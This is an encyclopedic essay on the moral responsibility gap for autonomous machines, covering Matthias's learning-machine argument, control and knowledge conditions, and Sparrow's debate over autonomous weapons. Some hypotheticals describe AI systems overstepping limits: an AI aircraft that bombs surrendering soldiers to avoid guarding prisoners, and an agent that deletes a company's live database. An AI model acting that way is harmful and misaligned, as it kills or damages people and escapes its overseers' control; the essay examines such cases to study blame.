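# The moral responsibility gap for autonomous AI systems, and why philosophers often begin with humans removed

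## Moral responsibility and the ordinary rule for machines

A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame or owe an answer, though nobody meets the conditions for either. Philosophers use the term mostly for harms caused by machines acting on their own, such as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian or a diagnostic program tells a healthy patient that she has lung cancer. The people who built and bought the machine did not choose that result and perhaps could not have foreseen it, and it makes little sense to resent the machine. The term entered the debate about machines with Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024) describes a field in which many scholars look for ways to fill such gaps while others deny that there are any.

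Which side is right depends on what it takes for a person to be responsible for something. Philosophers worked on that question long before they considered computers, and people arguing about machines use their answers.

### Four kinds of responsibility

A person is morally responsible for an act or omission when he or she can properly be blamed or praised for it, or asked to give reasons for it. The word "responsible" has at least three other common uses, and one small accident can illustrate them all. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, Duff (2009) imagines a driver who runs into a car parked outside its owner's house.

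The driver is *causally* responsible, whatever his excuse, because his driving produced the damage. He also has *role* responsibilities, the duties that come with being a driver, such as watching the road and keeping the steering and brakes in order, and he had these before anything went wrong. He is *legally* responsible for whatever a court may convict him of or make him pay for. He is *morally* responsible if the owner can properly blame him or call on him to justify himself.

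Depending on the details, the driver can have some of these kinds of responsibility without the others. If the steering failed without warning in a car he maintained well, he caused the damage but did everything his role required, and he is not to blame. If the steering failed because he never had it checked, he still could not have avoided the collision at that moment, but the owner of the damaged property can blame him for the earlier neglect. If he wasn't paying attention, he is morally at fault, yet under English law he is not guilty of criminal damage, which requires intention or recklessness. The law can also convict people who are not morally at fault, so neither a conviction nor an acquittal settles whether someone is morally to blame. Duff cites an English water pollution offence that applies even to people who did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that they were polluting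 anything, and considers such convictions unjust.

*Hart on Responsibility* sets out a similar list by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. The last is a useful addition, and concerns whether someone can be responsible for anything at all. Adults normally can, but very young children and animals cannot, however much damage they cause. Most of the writing on responsibility gaps treats present-day machines the same way as these children and animals.

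### Control and knowledge

The usual account of moral responsibility has two conditions. The control condition requires that the person had suitable control over what happened. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were bringing about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) reports that philosophers usually treat each condition as necessary and the two together as sufficient. Duff illustrates how each can fail with a guest who breaks a Ming vase while walking down a hall. If a child ran into the guest and sent him stumbling, he lacked control. If somebody had just put the vase behind a door that he then opened, he lacked knowledge. He is not to blame in either case, even though he broke the vase.

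Matthias takes the vague phrase "suitable control" from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose 1998 book *Responsibility and Control* gives it more content. On their account, a person controls an action when it comes from the person's own decision-making and that decision-making responds to reasons. Someone under hypnosis lacks this control, since he would do the same thing whatever reasons there were against it. Fischer and Ravizza think a person can have it even when no alternative is open to him. Oddly, Matthias borrows their notion but adds that the person must be able to choose among alternatives. The difference matters much less here than in debates about free will, because an operator who can neither steer a machine nor stop it lacks control over its movements on either view. Matthias sets determinism aside anyway, arguing that societies have to assign responsibility however that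 debate comes out.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of the knowledge condition, a man named John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, his ignorance seems to excuse him. But suppose he works at the gym, threw away the operating booklet unread and ignored a warning sign above the button. Most philosophers would then say that his ignorance is his own fault and does not excuse him. His responsibility for Mary's broken arm is derivative, meaning that it comes from an earlier fault. The encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility* entry quotes a general principle from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, that an agent who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, provided the agent meets the knowledge condition for that effect.

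Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, argue that ignorance is culpable only if it traces back to a moment when the person knowingly did wrong. On this view, John is not to blame if he threw the booklet away without a thought. Critics find this far too lenient. A babysitter who forgets about an infant's allergy and feeds the infant the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though the allergy never crossed her mind. The phrase "should have known" fits the critics' view, as does ordinary talk of negligence. The same view allows us to blame an engineer for careless testing, which is roughly comparable to John's failure to read the booklet.

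Philosophers also disagree about how specific the foresight must be. Some hold that John must have believed that Mary might break her arm, while others think it enough if he believed that someone might get hurt. This distinction matters a great deal for autonomous machines, even if it seems trivial for treadmills. Anyone who sells self-driving cars knows that such cars sometimes hit people, but nobody knows in advance which person, on which road, or what will go wrong inside the software. The seller therefore meets the condition if general foresight is enough. Kiener argues in *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?* that the condition becomes very hard to meet if it requires something more specific.

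### Blame and the quality of a person's will

A rival tradition starts from the quality of a person's will instead of from control and knowledge. It holds that blame responds to the regard or disregard for others that the person's conduct shows. This view goes back to Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). If someone treads on my hand, Strawson writes, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident while trying to help or out of contempt, but I will resent the contempt in a way that I will not resent the accident. Pleas such as "He didn't know" or "He couldn't help it" work by showing that the injury was compatible with the goodwill we expect from one another.

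On this view, control and knowledge matter mainly as evidence. Some of Strawson's successors go further and drop them as strict requirements. For example, a friend who forgets your birthday did not choose to forget, but forgetting may still show how little he cares. This might seem to offer a way around the responsibility gap, since if blame never required control, losing control of a machine need not end blame.

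A theory that ties blame to a person's character, judgement or regard for others doesn't avoid the responsibility gap, at least not in the hard cases. Kiener describes an autonomous car that hits a pedestrian through bad luck, with no negligence by anyone. The accident reflects badly on nobody's character, judgement or regard for others, so under this theory nobody is to blame. If a company had rushed a half-tested car onto public roads, the accident would reflect badly on its managers' regard for pedestrians. But when everyone has taken due care, this theory leads to the same result as the standard one. The two theories may also be less opposed than they seem, since De Mesel, in *P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility*, finds that Strawson himself later accepted both a knowledge condition and the ability to do otherwise as requirements for responsibility.

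Moral responsibility also has parts, and a harm can leave a gap in one part and not in another. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, separates three:

- An action is *attributable* to a person when it expresses that person's character or values.
- A person is *answerable* for an action when others may properly ask for the reasons behind it.
- A person is *accountable* for an action when others may properly blame the person for it, or hold the person to a demand that the action flouted.

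The owner of the damaged car shows why the second and third need separate names. Ideally, she would not blame the driver on the spot, because the accident might not have been his fault. But she would expect him to explain himself, and she could fairly criticise him if he shrugged and walked off. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), adds that an answerable person explains what he took himself to be doing and why it seemed worth doing, whereas an eyewitness only reports what happened.

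### What "autonomous" means, and where the people are

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), autonomy in computer science tends to mean that a robot or program can carry out complex tasks by itself, in unpredictable surroundings, for long periods. An autonomous system in this sense, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, selects and carries out actions without a person directing each step. A vacuum cleaner is not autonomous in the sense used in moral philosophy, which comes from Immanuel Kant and means governing oneself by reasons that one has thought about and accepts.

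Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that conflating the two does real harm. Suppose a software agent deletes a company's live database, and the vendor explains that the agent acted autonomously. This sounds like an explanation, and even faintly suggests that the agent is the culprit, but it leaves out the people who set the agent's permissions, designed its training and approved its release. Medsker and Virmani are right that the word "autonomously" can mislead in this way, but this does not show that any of those people is to blame. Identifying an earlier human decision establishes only causal responsibility, since a person can set a permission without having any reason to expect the deletion. Blaming that person also requires showing that they had control and knowledge.

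The responsibility gap does not depend on machines having minds. Matthias declines to discuss whether artificial intelligence is real intelligence, because the gap concerns the human side of the relationship between people and machines.

Engineers describe the human side with phrases about a "loop", the cycle in which a machine takes in information and acts on it. Take a program that issues refunds to a shop's customers. With a person *in* the loop, a clerk must approve each refund before the money goes out. With a person *on* the loop, the program pays by itself while a clerk watches and can intervene. With people *out of* the loop, nobody approves the refunds or watches the program. The same program could run in all three ways, so the phrases describe an arrangement, not a type of machine. They also cover only the time when the machine is acting. Even when nobody is in the loop, people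 still wrote the program, decided to use it and capped the size of a refund. A clerk who can intervene in principle may lack the time or information for that to count as control.

### The operator, the manufacturer and nobody

Until recently, most machines raised no special puzzle about responsibility. Under the ordinary rule, as Matthias describes it, the operator is responsible for what a machine does while it works as its manufacturer specified. If the machine departs from the specification because of a construction flaw, the manufacturer is responsible. Sometimes neither is at fault, and then nobody is responsible.

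The operating manual connects the rule to the control condition. It lists how the machine will respond to the operator's actions. With this list, the operator can predict what the machine will do, so she can control it and use it to carry out her own decisions. Matthias says that the manual in this way transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, and that the operator signals her acceptance of responsibility by switching the machine on.

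The manual does not have to be written down. Candles come without one, but everyone in a given society knows roughly how to use a candle and what it can do. If a man uses a candle properly and burns his house down, Matthias holds him fully responsible, because candles are known to set things alight. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because explosions are not in the unwritten manual and the man therefore had little or no control over that part of the candle's behaviour.

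Matthias illustrates the "nobody" case with a vehicle on Mars that a NASA technician drives by remote control from Earth. A sandstorm has ruined the visibility, and radio signals take 20 minutes to travel between the planets, so the technician sees each obstacle long after the vehicle has reached it. The vehicle falls into a hole and is lost. Matthias says that neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible. Society treats the loss as an accident and spreads the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does with other accidents.

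The rule is a good first approximation, but it is rougher than Matthias makes it look, partly because he mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Suppose the candle exploded because of a flaw in the wax that no reasonable inspection could have caught. Making the manufacturer pay may be sensible policy, but blaming it is harder to justify, since by the knowledge condition it did nothing wrong. The Mars verdict clears the technician at the controls, but if somebody recklessly decided to keep driving in a sandstorm, that person is responsible for the loss. The rule also covers only two parties, the manufacturer and the operator. Current writing on AI often splits Matthias's operator into a *deployer*, such as a hospital that puts a machine to use, and an *operator* proper, such as the nurse who is running or watching it at the time. The *developer*, who builds the system, takes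 the manufacturer's place.

Even in its rough form, the rule explains why losing a Mars vehicle doesn't strike people as unjust. The loss is unlucky and expensive, but nobody seems to deserve blame for it, so there is no responsibility gap. The rule also relies heavily on the manual, because responsibility can be divided between operator and manufacturer only if someone can say beforehand what the machine will do. Matthias's argument for a gap starts from machines that keep learning after they leave the factory.

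## How a learning machine opens a responsibility gap

Matthias argues that the ordinary rule breaks down for machines that change their own rules while people are using them. His argument has four steps:

1. A person is morally responsible for what a machine does only if that person has suitable control over it.
2. A person has suitable control over a machine only if he or she can predict how it will behave.
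3. If a machine changes its own rules during use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict how it will behave.
4. Therefore, neither the maker nor the operator is responsible for what such a machine does.

The argument starts with the control condition, which Matthias treats as a matter of justice because it is unfair to blame people for events they could not control. He links control to prediction through his account of the operating manual. If nobody can write a reliable manual for a machine, its operator does not really control it.

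The step from unpredictability to lack of control is the weakest part of the argument. People often control things that they can't predict in detail. Someone walking a young dog can't predict what it will lunge at next, but she can hold on to the lead. Similarly, an operator with a working stop button has some control over an unpredictable machine, as long as she can see trouble coming. Matthias therefore also needs the claim that nobody can usefully supervise these machines. He supports it by pointing out that people often want them where no human expert is available.

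The claim about unpredictability rests on a survey of programming techniques, in which the programmer loses a little more control at each stage. In a conventional program, a person writes every instruction, so someone can find the faulty line if something goes wrong. An expert system, such as a program for diagnosing motor faults, draws its own conclusions from a list of facts and rules, but people can still read and correct the list. A neural network instead stores what it has learned in the strengths of a great many connections, and the only way to find out what it will do is to run test cases. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results. If it keeps doing this after release, its behavior can change in ways that earlier tests didn't show.

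The machine's surroundings gain influence over its behaviour as the programmer's influence shrinks. How a learning elevator behaves on a given morning depends partly on all its past passengers, whom the company that built it has never met.

### Four machines

Matthias applies the argument to four machines. One is a new version of the Mars vehicle that steers itself. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a picture of the ground and an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and it later avoids ground that looks difficult. Suppose it falls into a hole. The ordinary rule no longer makes the operator responsible, because she gave no command that sent it there. Nor does the rule make the manufacturer responsible, because the programmer can reply that the method was sensible and the code correct. The vehicle relied on pictures it took after landing, which were not part of the original program.

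The second machine is an elevator system in an office tower, which learns traffic patterns to keep waiting times short. One day it leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. There is no real operator to hold responsible, since passengers only press buttons. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the average wait will approach the minimum, but that would not show how long any particular passenger will wait. Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be to blame for selling the elevators without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate question.

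The third is a program that looks for cancer cells in microscope images of lung tissue. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. A healthy patient is then told that she has cancer. The program is working as specified, so under the rule its users would be responsible, but they lack the expertise to check the result. The designers would not be responsible either, because they deliberately chose the less dangerous kind of error. This case fits the argument badly. Matthias never says that the program keeps learning in the clinic, and its designers knew that there would be false alarms, though not which patients would get them. Matthias answers that a forecast of the overall error rate is no guarantee against a particular error.

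The last machine is AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999 and that could learn new words and new ways of walking. Matthias imagines an advanced version that tries out different gaits, settles on galloping because it saves battery power, and runs into a small child. Under the ordinary rule, the parents accepted responsibility when they switched the robot on, but they had no reason to expect it to gallop. The manufacturer built the robot to adjust its gait, and this feature worked perfectly. Matthias doesn't say who is responsible, but this is his best example because the robot picked up a dangerous habit that nobody gave it. Still, a company that lets a robot experiment with its gait around children could surely foresee that it might speed up. Philosophers disagreed about whether such general foresight is enough for blame when they discussed John and the treadmill.

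### Why errors are part of learning

Matthias thinks that machines that learn by trial and error will make errors even if nobody designed or built them badly, contrary to what people usually assume about machines. He imagines software that controls the elevators in a tower where floor 34 is hosting a week-long conference. The software should keep idle elevators at floor 34 during the conference and stop doing so afterwards. If nobody tells it that the conference is over, it can detect the change only by sometimes sending idle elevators elsewhere and checking whether waiting times improve. Some of these trials will make waiting times worse, but the software can't improve without them, so its maker has to permit errors instead of eliminating them.

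The ordinary rule makes the manufacturer responsible only for flaws. If one of these trials stranded the executive, the elevator was doing what it has to do to learn, so there is no flaw to blame anyone for.

But this shows only that *some* errors are unavoidable. The manufacturer could add a fixed rule that sends an elevator to anyone who has waited five minutes and let the software experiment within that limit. The robot dog could have a speed limit. So even when an error comes from a trial, it makes sense to ask why the maker allowed trials of that kind.

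Matthias defends the use of such unpredictable machines by arguing that simpler programs cannot handle planetary exploration, traffic control or automated diagnosis, and that most citizens would not want to give these up. His argument is more convincing for cancer diagnosis than for robot dogs.

### Models that stop learning before release

Much of today's AI does not fit Matthias's description well. An AI agent is usually a program built around a large language model, and most such models stop learning before release. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of constant updates. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) adds that new training can erase old abilities and that each update needs new safety checks.

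A frozen model of this kind is easier to predict than Matthias's elevator, since its developer can test the exact version that customers will use. But it is still a neural network, and nobody can work out from its connections how it will respond to every untested request. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, report that recent worries about gaps concern the opacity and complexity of AI at least as much as learning. Matthias's argument can still work for frozen models if its third step refers to machines that are too opaque to predict, but how far it applies is then a matter of degree, because a developer who tests a frozen model thoroughly will know quite a lot about how it behaves.

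Frozen models can also learn in use, in a sense, if engineers give them a separate memory. Tablan and colleagues set a customer-service agent 97 simulated banking tasks, with four attempts at each. After every attempt, the agent was told whether it had succeeded and wrote a short rule for next time. With one model, its success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent without a memory, and 2.6 times when it also received the correct solution after each failure.

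An agent like this comes close to what Matthias had in mind, because its behaviour depends on experience gathered after release. But its rules are in plain language, so people can read and correct them, as they can with an old-fashioned expert system. They may not do so, however, and no human edited the memory in this experiment. Many agents can also share one memory store, so a rule that one agent wrote after dealing with one customer could affect how another agent treats somebody else.

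### Gaps, accidents and negligence

Even if Matthias is right that nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does, it doesn't follow that there is a responsibility gap. Nobody was responsible for losing the first Mars vehicle in the sandstorm either, and that was just an accident. Da Silva defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories can assign to people and how much we firmly intuit that someone should bear. On this definition, there can be a gap even when somebody is partly to blame. Suppose an engineer skips one minor check and a self-driving car later kills three people. She is at fault, but her fault may seem far too small for what happened.

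When a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution, the owner may want someone to blame, but Da Silva notes that all sides consider this unreasonable. There is no firm intuition that anyone should answer for the storm, so there is no responsibility gap. To explain why machines might be different, he uses three conditions from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. There is a gap if something that acts but is not a full moral agent does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who did the same thing would have been responsible.

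Matthias's own cases give mixed results on this test. A man who galloped around an apartment and knocked over a child would be to blame, and an elevator attendant who ignored a passenger for half an hour would at least owe her an explanation. But a human driver on Mars who carefully avoided all the ground that looked difficult, then fell into a hole that looked unlike anything he had seen before, would have done nothing wrong. Nor would a pathologist who followed a sensible policy of reporting cancer when in doubt. These last two cases look more like accidents than responsibility gaps.

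If someone was negligent, we can blame that person, and the gap shrinks or disappears. A company that never tested its robot dog near people cannot excuse itself by saying it didn't know about the galloping. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023) applies this idea to medicine, using Holly Smith's term "benighting act" for an act by which a person culpably damages their own knowledge. The paper argues that a hospital that adopts an AI system it cannot understand is culpably ignorant of the reasons for its diagnoses, but that a hospital that refuses the system is culpably ignorant too, because it remains subject to human error and bias. This goes too far, because if the hospital will be ignorant of something important whatever it does, its ignorance alone can't show that it did anything wrong.

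Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that a harm caused by an autonomous machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of someone such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator. To answer them, a defender of gaps needs a case in which everyone took proper care and blame still seems called for. The galloping dog might be such a case if its maker tested it thoroughly, but some people would understandably call that an accident.

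Finally, there may be a guilty person whom nobody can identify. If a company loses its test records, investigators may never learn which engineer skipped a test, even though one of them did. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, calls this an "epistemic responsibility gap" and wants to separate it from cases in which control over a machine does not lie where it should. AI agents can make it hard to know even which people or organisations to investigate. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) discusses a case in which someone other than the agent's owner made the request, and leaves open whether the owner, the person who made the request or the organisation that deployed the agent should bear responsibility. Uncertainty about which of them is responsible does not show that none of them is.

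### Four gaps in one diagnosis

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias described only one of at least four responsibility gaps. They use a different example for each, but the lung-cancer program can illustrate all four. Suppose a public hospital uses it and wrongly tells a woman she has cancer.

- There is a *culpability gap* if nobody can fairly be blamed. The doctor, the hospital and the designers all took care, and none of them could have foreseen this particular mistake.
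- There is a *moral accountability gap* if people cannot explain their conduct to one another. The woman asks her doctor why he thought she had cancer, and he has no idea what it was about the image that produced the result.
- There is a *public accountability gap* if citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. A local newspaper asks the hospital why the program gives so many false alarms, but a private supplier made the important choices and keeps the details secret.
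- There is an *active responsibility gap* if people do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or are not able or motivated to carry it out. The supplier's managers care about the program's technical performance and don't think that frightened patients are their concern.

Only some of these problems depend on learning. A supplier can keep a simple program secret too, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies could produce culpability gaps long before learning machines existed.

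Da Silva objects that the four problems have different causes and need different solutions. Requiring suppliers to explain their programs might satisfy the newspaper but still leave nobody to blame for the diagnosis. His own definition covers both missing explanations and missing blame, but he sees little reason to put the other problems under the same name. The active responsibility gap fits especially badly, because if the managers should have thought about frightened patients and didn't, that is a reason to blame them, and the culpability gap begins to narrow. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are still right that the problems are connected, since people who expect to escape blame have less incentive to be careful.

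### The retribution gap

Victims may want compensation, punishment, or both. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, considers compensation the easier problem, because the law can make a company pay without proof of fault or can set up an insurance fund. Retributive punishment, which people receive because they deserve it, is harder to arrange. Danaher holds that people deserve it only for harm they intended or caused through recklessness or gross negligence. Robots lack the mental states this requires. Their designers usually won't deserve punishment either, because they did not expect the harm and each member of a large team contributed only a little.

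Danaher cites psychological research suggesting that people punish according to what they think a wrongdoer deserves, even when they say they care more about deterrence. He says there is a *retribution gap* when people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. This gap can exist without a responsibility gap. A merely careless engineer is to blame for the harm, but by Danaher's standard she does not deserve retributive punishment.

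Danaher admits that a strict believer in retribution should see nothing wrong here, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. He worries more that frustrated people may punish a scapegoat or lose trust in the courts. He adds that opponents of retribution may see a chance to argue for a legal system focused on reducing harm.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested some of these ideas on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants read about a military aircraft, piloted by either a human or an AI system, that bombs surrendering soldiers. On a seven-point scale, they rated the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one. The AI's average rating was still above the midpoint overall, though not clearly so in Japan. When the pilot was an AI, participants assigned more responsibility to the general who sent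 the aircraft. The average rating for pilot and general together was about the same in both versions.

This supports Danaher's claim that people want someone to blame. However, the questions were about responsibility, not punishment, and people may react differently to a war crime than to a wrong diagnosis. It also suggests that people will often find a target, even if it is the wrong one. Danaher warns that manufacturers could exploit this by designing robots that attract blame, which would be especially troubling if the manufacturers deserved the blame themselves.

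## Autonomous weapons and the search for someone to blame

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) extended Matthias's worry from four machines that kill no one to weapons. He concluded, more strongly than Matthias, that armies should not use highly autonomous weapons because nobody could fairly be held responsible for the people they kill.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI system, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. He leaves human approval out of the scenario because he expects military pressure to remove that safeguard eventually. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the orders were clear. The system detected that the soldiers were surrendering and bombed them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be expensive, or to frighten other enemy troops. A human pilot who did this would face trial for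 a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI system does it.

His argument works by elimination:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody whom we can justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The candidates are the people who designed the weapon, the officer who ordered its use and the weapon itself.
3. The designers are not responsible, unless they were negligent.
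4. The officer is not responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses to do.
5. The weapon is not responsible, because it makes no sense to punish it.
6. Therefore, it is wrong to fight with such a weapon.

An argument like this fails if its list of candidates is incomplete or if it rules out any of them too quickly. Critics have made both objections, and some also reject the first premise.

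### The designers and the commanding officer

Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing careful designers. First, they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the people who use it anyway take on the responsibility. Second, a weapon that learns from experience can make choices that its designers neither predicted nor encouraged. He thinks blaming the designers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

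The warning only moves responsibility to the army, so the argument depends on the second reason. The comparison with parents doesn't help much. We excuse the parents of grown children partly because the children can now answer for themselves, and Sparrow denies that the weapon can do this.

The officer is a more obvious candidate, and Sparrow accepts that she is responsible when she uses existing weapons. If she orders long-range shelling, she knows some shells may miss their targets, and she is responsible for any deaths they cause. He thinks this changes once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because her orders then influence what it does without determining it. The more autonomous the weapon, the less fair it is to hold her responsible for its choices.

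*The Start Button Problem* (2025) answers that the officer did have control, since she could have left the weapon switched off, and that she could foresee errors, since she knew it would operate by itself. This is convincing for errors, but Sparrow's aircraft didn't make one. An officer who knows that a weapon sometimes mistakes tractors for tanks has accepted the risk of that mistake, but not obviously the risk that it will massacre prisoners to avoid guarding them. Even if she should have foreseen the massacre, she took a careless risk, which is a lesser wrong than murder.

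Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that the law of war requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of their weapons. Commanders therefore may not use a weapon whose behaviour they can't reliably understand in the setting where they want to use it, and those who authorise it anyway are culpable. This makes Sparrow's case harder to construct. If the aircraft was too unpredictable to use, the officer is to blame for using it. If it was predictable enough, a massacre should have been very unlikely, though one could still happen without the officer having done anything wrong.

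### Child soldiers and the chain of command

Sparrow explains the problem by comparing autonomous weapons with child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes real choices, so the adults who sent him don't fully control whom he shoots. But he does not understand killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to be in a similar position for the foreseeable future, with too much autonomy for anyone else to be held responsible for what they do, but too little to be held responsible themselves.

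Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use this comparison to argue against him. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that has operated in northern Uganda, abducted children and made them fight. Simpson and Müller think it is clear that its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings these children carried out. It is negligent to give people a dangerous task they are not competent to do, just as it is negligent to let a learner driver drive alone.

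Simpson and Müller accept that a killing by children can sometimes leave nobody fully responsible. Their example is the 1993 murder of a toddler, James Bulger, by two ten-year-old boys in Britain, which they presume the boys' parents could not have foreseen. But the case differs from a military one because nobody had armed the boys and sent them into battle.

Sparrow's best answer is that this kind of negligence depends on the incompetence of whoever or whatever is sent. He notes that a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. If tests show that an autonomous weapon obeys the laws of war more consistently than trained adults do, sending it is no more negligent than sending an ordinary platoon. If the platoon unexpectedly massacres prisoners, its commander may have a good excuse. An officer whose autonomous weapon did the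 same would have that excuse too, but only the platoon contains soldiers who can stand trial.

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke (2013) assigns responsibility through the military chain of command, which divides it among people at different levels and limits their autonomy. He argues that if an autonomous weapon operates within this system, its creators and its civilian and military superiors are responsible for what it does. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, similarly regards the weapon as a sophisticated tool. He thinks shared responsibility is enough when combined with command responsibility, the legal idea that superiors can be held responsible for crimes they should have prevented.

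These proposals expose a weakness in Sparrow's list. He asks whether the designers or one officer could answer for the whole massacre. He doesn't consider the general who approved the weapon for use near prisoners, the minister who bought it, or the possibility that several people each answer for part of it. Yet he concedes in a note that people can share responsibility for an autonomous agent's actions, for example by assisting it.

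However, a chain of command normally ends with a soldier. When a soldier murders a prisoner against orders, his superiors may be at fault for training or supervising him badly, but he is the murderer. If a robot replaces him, his superiors keep their share of the responsibility, but nobody bears his. Schulzke's approach works best when the army leaves the weapon little to decide, for example by letting it attack only tanks in a marked area. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that somebody could agree in advance to take on the soldier's share.

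### Tool or agent

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, argues that an autonomous weapon either is a moral agent, able to guide itself by moral reasons, or is not, with no middle ground. If it isn't, the people who built and used it are responsible to the extent that they should have known what they were contributing to and could have done otherwise. If none of them could have known, the deaths were an accident, like those from any unforeseeable equipment failure. If the weapon is a moral agent, it is responsible for what it does, but it may also have rights, so switching it off or making it fight our wars could be seriously wrong.

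In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), Robillard says that a weapon that isn't an agent is a social institution in physical form. People have agreed on a procedure for making decisions, and it makes no moral difference whether a computer or an office full of workers carries it out. He considers the opposite view incoherent and also dangerous, because engineers and officers who think that a weapon's actions have little to do with their own decisions may not ask what they did wrong.

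Sparrow can reply that children already occupy the middle ground. We can say without contradiction that a six-year-old decided to hit his sister and that he is much less responsible than an adult would be. Robillard himself writes that an autonomous weapon would be responsible in proportion to its autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with a strict choice between two possibilities. If autonomy comes in degrees, a weapon could have enough of it to weaken its users' responsibility but too little to be fully responsible itself.

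Robillard's argument is more convincing for simpler weapons. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, defines lethal autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets without human intervention after somebody activates them. In 2007, Sparrow assumed weapons with something like their own desires and values, which this definition doesn't require. In *Robots and Respect*, a later paper, he suspects that his argument about responsibility needs this richer kind of autonomy, and he grants that some of the autonomous weapons then in development probably had no agency. For weapons like these, the comparison with artillery seems right.

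### Whether every death needs someone to blame

Sparrow's first premise comes from just war theory, which concerns when and how people may fight. He argues that we treat our enemies like vermin if nobody is answerable for killing them, and that the relatives of those killed are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The premise also has a practical basis, since nobody could prosecute war crimes for which nobody was responsible.

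Sparrow allows for accidents, so his premise covers only weapons whose killings *typically* leave nobody responsible. This causes trouble for his conclusion, because the best case for a gap was a reliable weapon that very rarely commits a massacre. If massacres are that rare, the weapon breaks his rule only if nobody is responsible for its ordinary killings either. He would have to say that an officer who sends it to destroy enemy tanks is not responsible when it does so, which is hard to believe.

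Simpson and Müller reject the premise. They start with a bridge that collapses in a flood and kills people, after rain that engineers would expect only once in 300 years. If a stronger bridge would have been a waste of resources, nobody is at fault for the deaths. They use the term *tolerance level* for how reliable a system must be. Engineers are to blame if they build a weapon that falls short of this level, officers if they use it outside its stated limits, and governments if they fail to regulate it. If they all do their jobs, the weapon might still attack, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be to blame.

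Civilians might object that they never agreed to this risk. To decide whether imposing it is fair, Simpson and Müller adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 of them will die unless somebody intervenes. There are four possible policies:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
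| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it does so by making a million people five times as likely to die as they were before. Policy G makes everyone safer, although it helps some people more than others. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons would resemble G if they were less dangerous to civilians than human soldiers are. The soldiers the weapons replaced would face no risk, and enemy civilians would face less. Policy H is fairer than G, but Simpson and Müller think nothing like it is available here.

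They conclude that an autonomous weapon must endanger enemy civilians less than an all-human army would, and must be as safe for them as technology allows. They leave open how many weapons will meet both conditions, and want governments to regulate autonomous weapons instead of banning them. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, is stricter and would prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop.

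Sparrow objects to judging weapons by whether they kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. An officer whose unit negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse this by pointing out that other units usually kill three. But this objection has little force against Simpson and Müller, who are discussing deaths that occur even when everyone has taken proper care.

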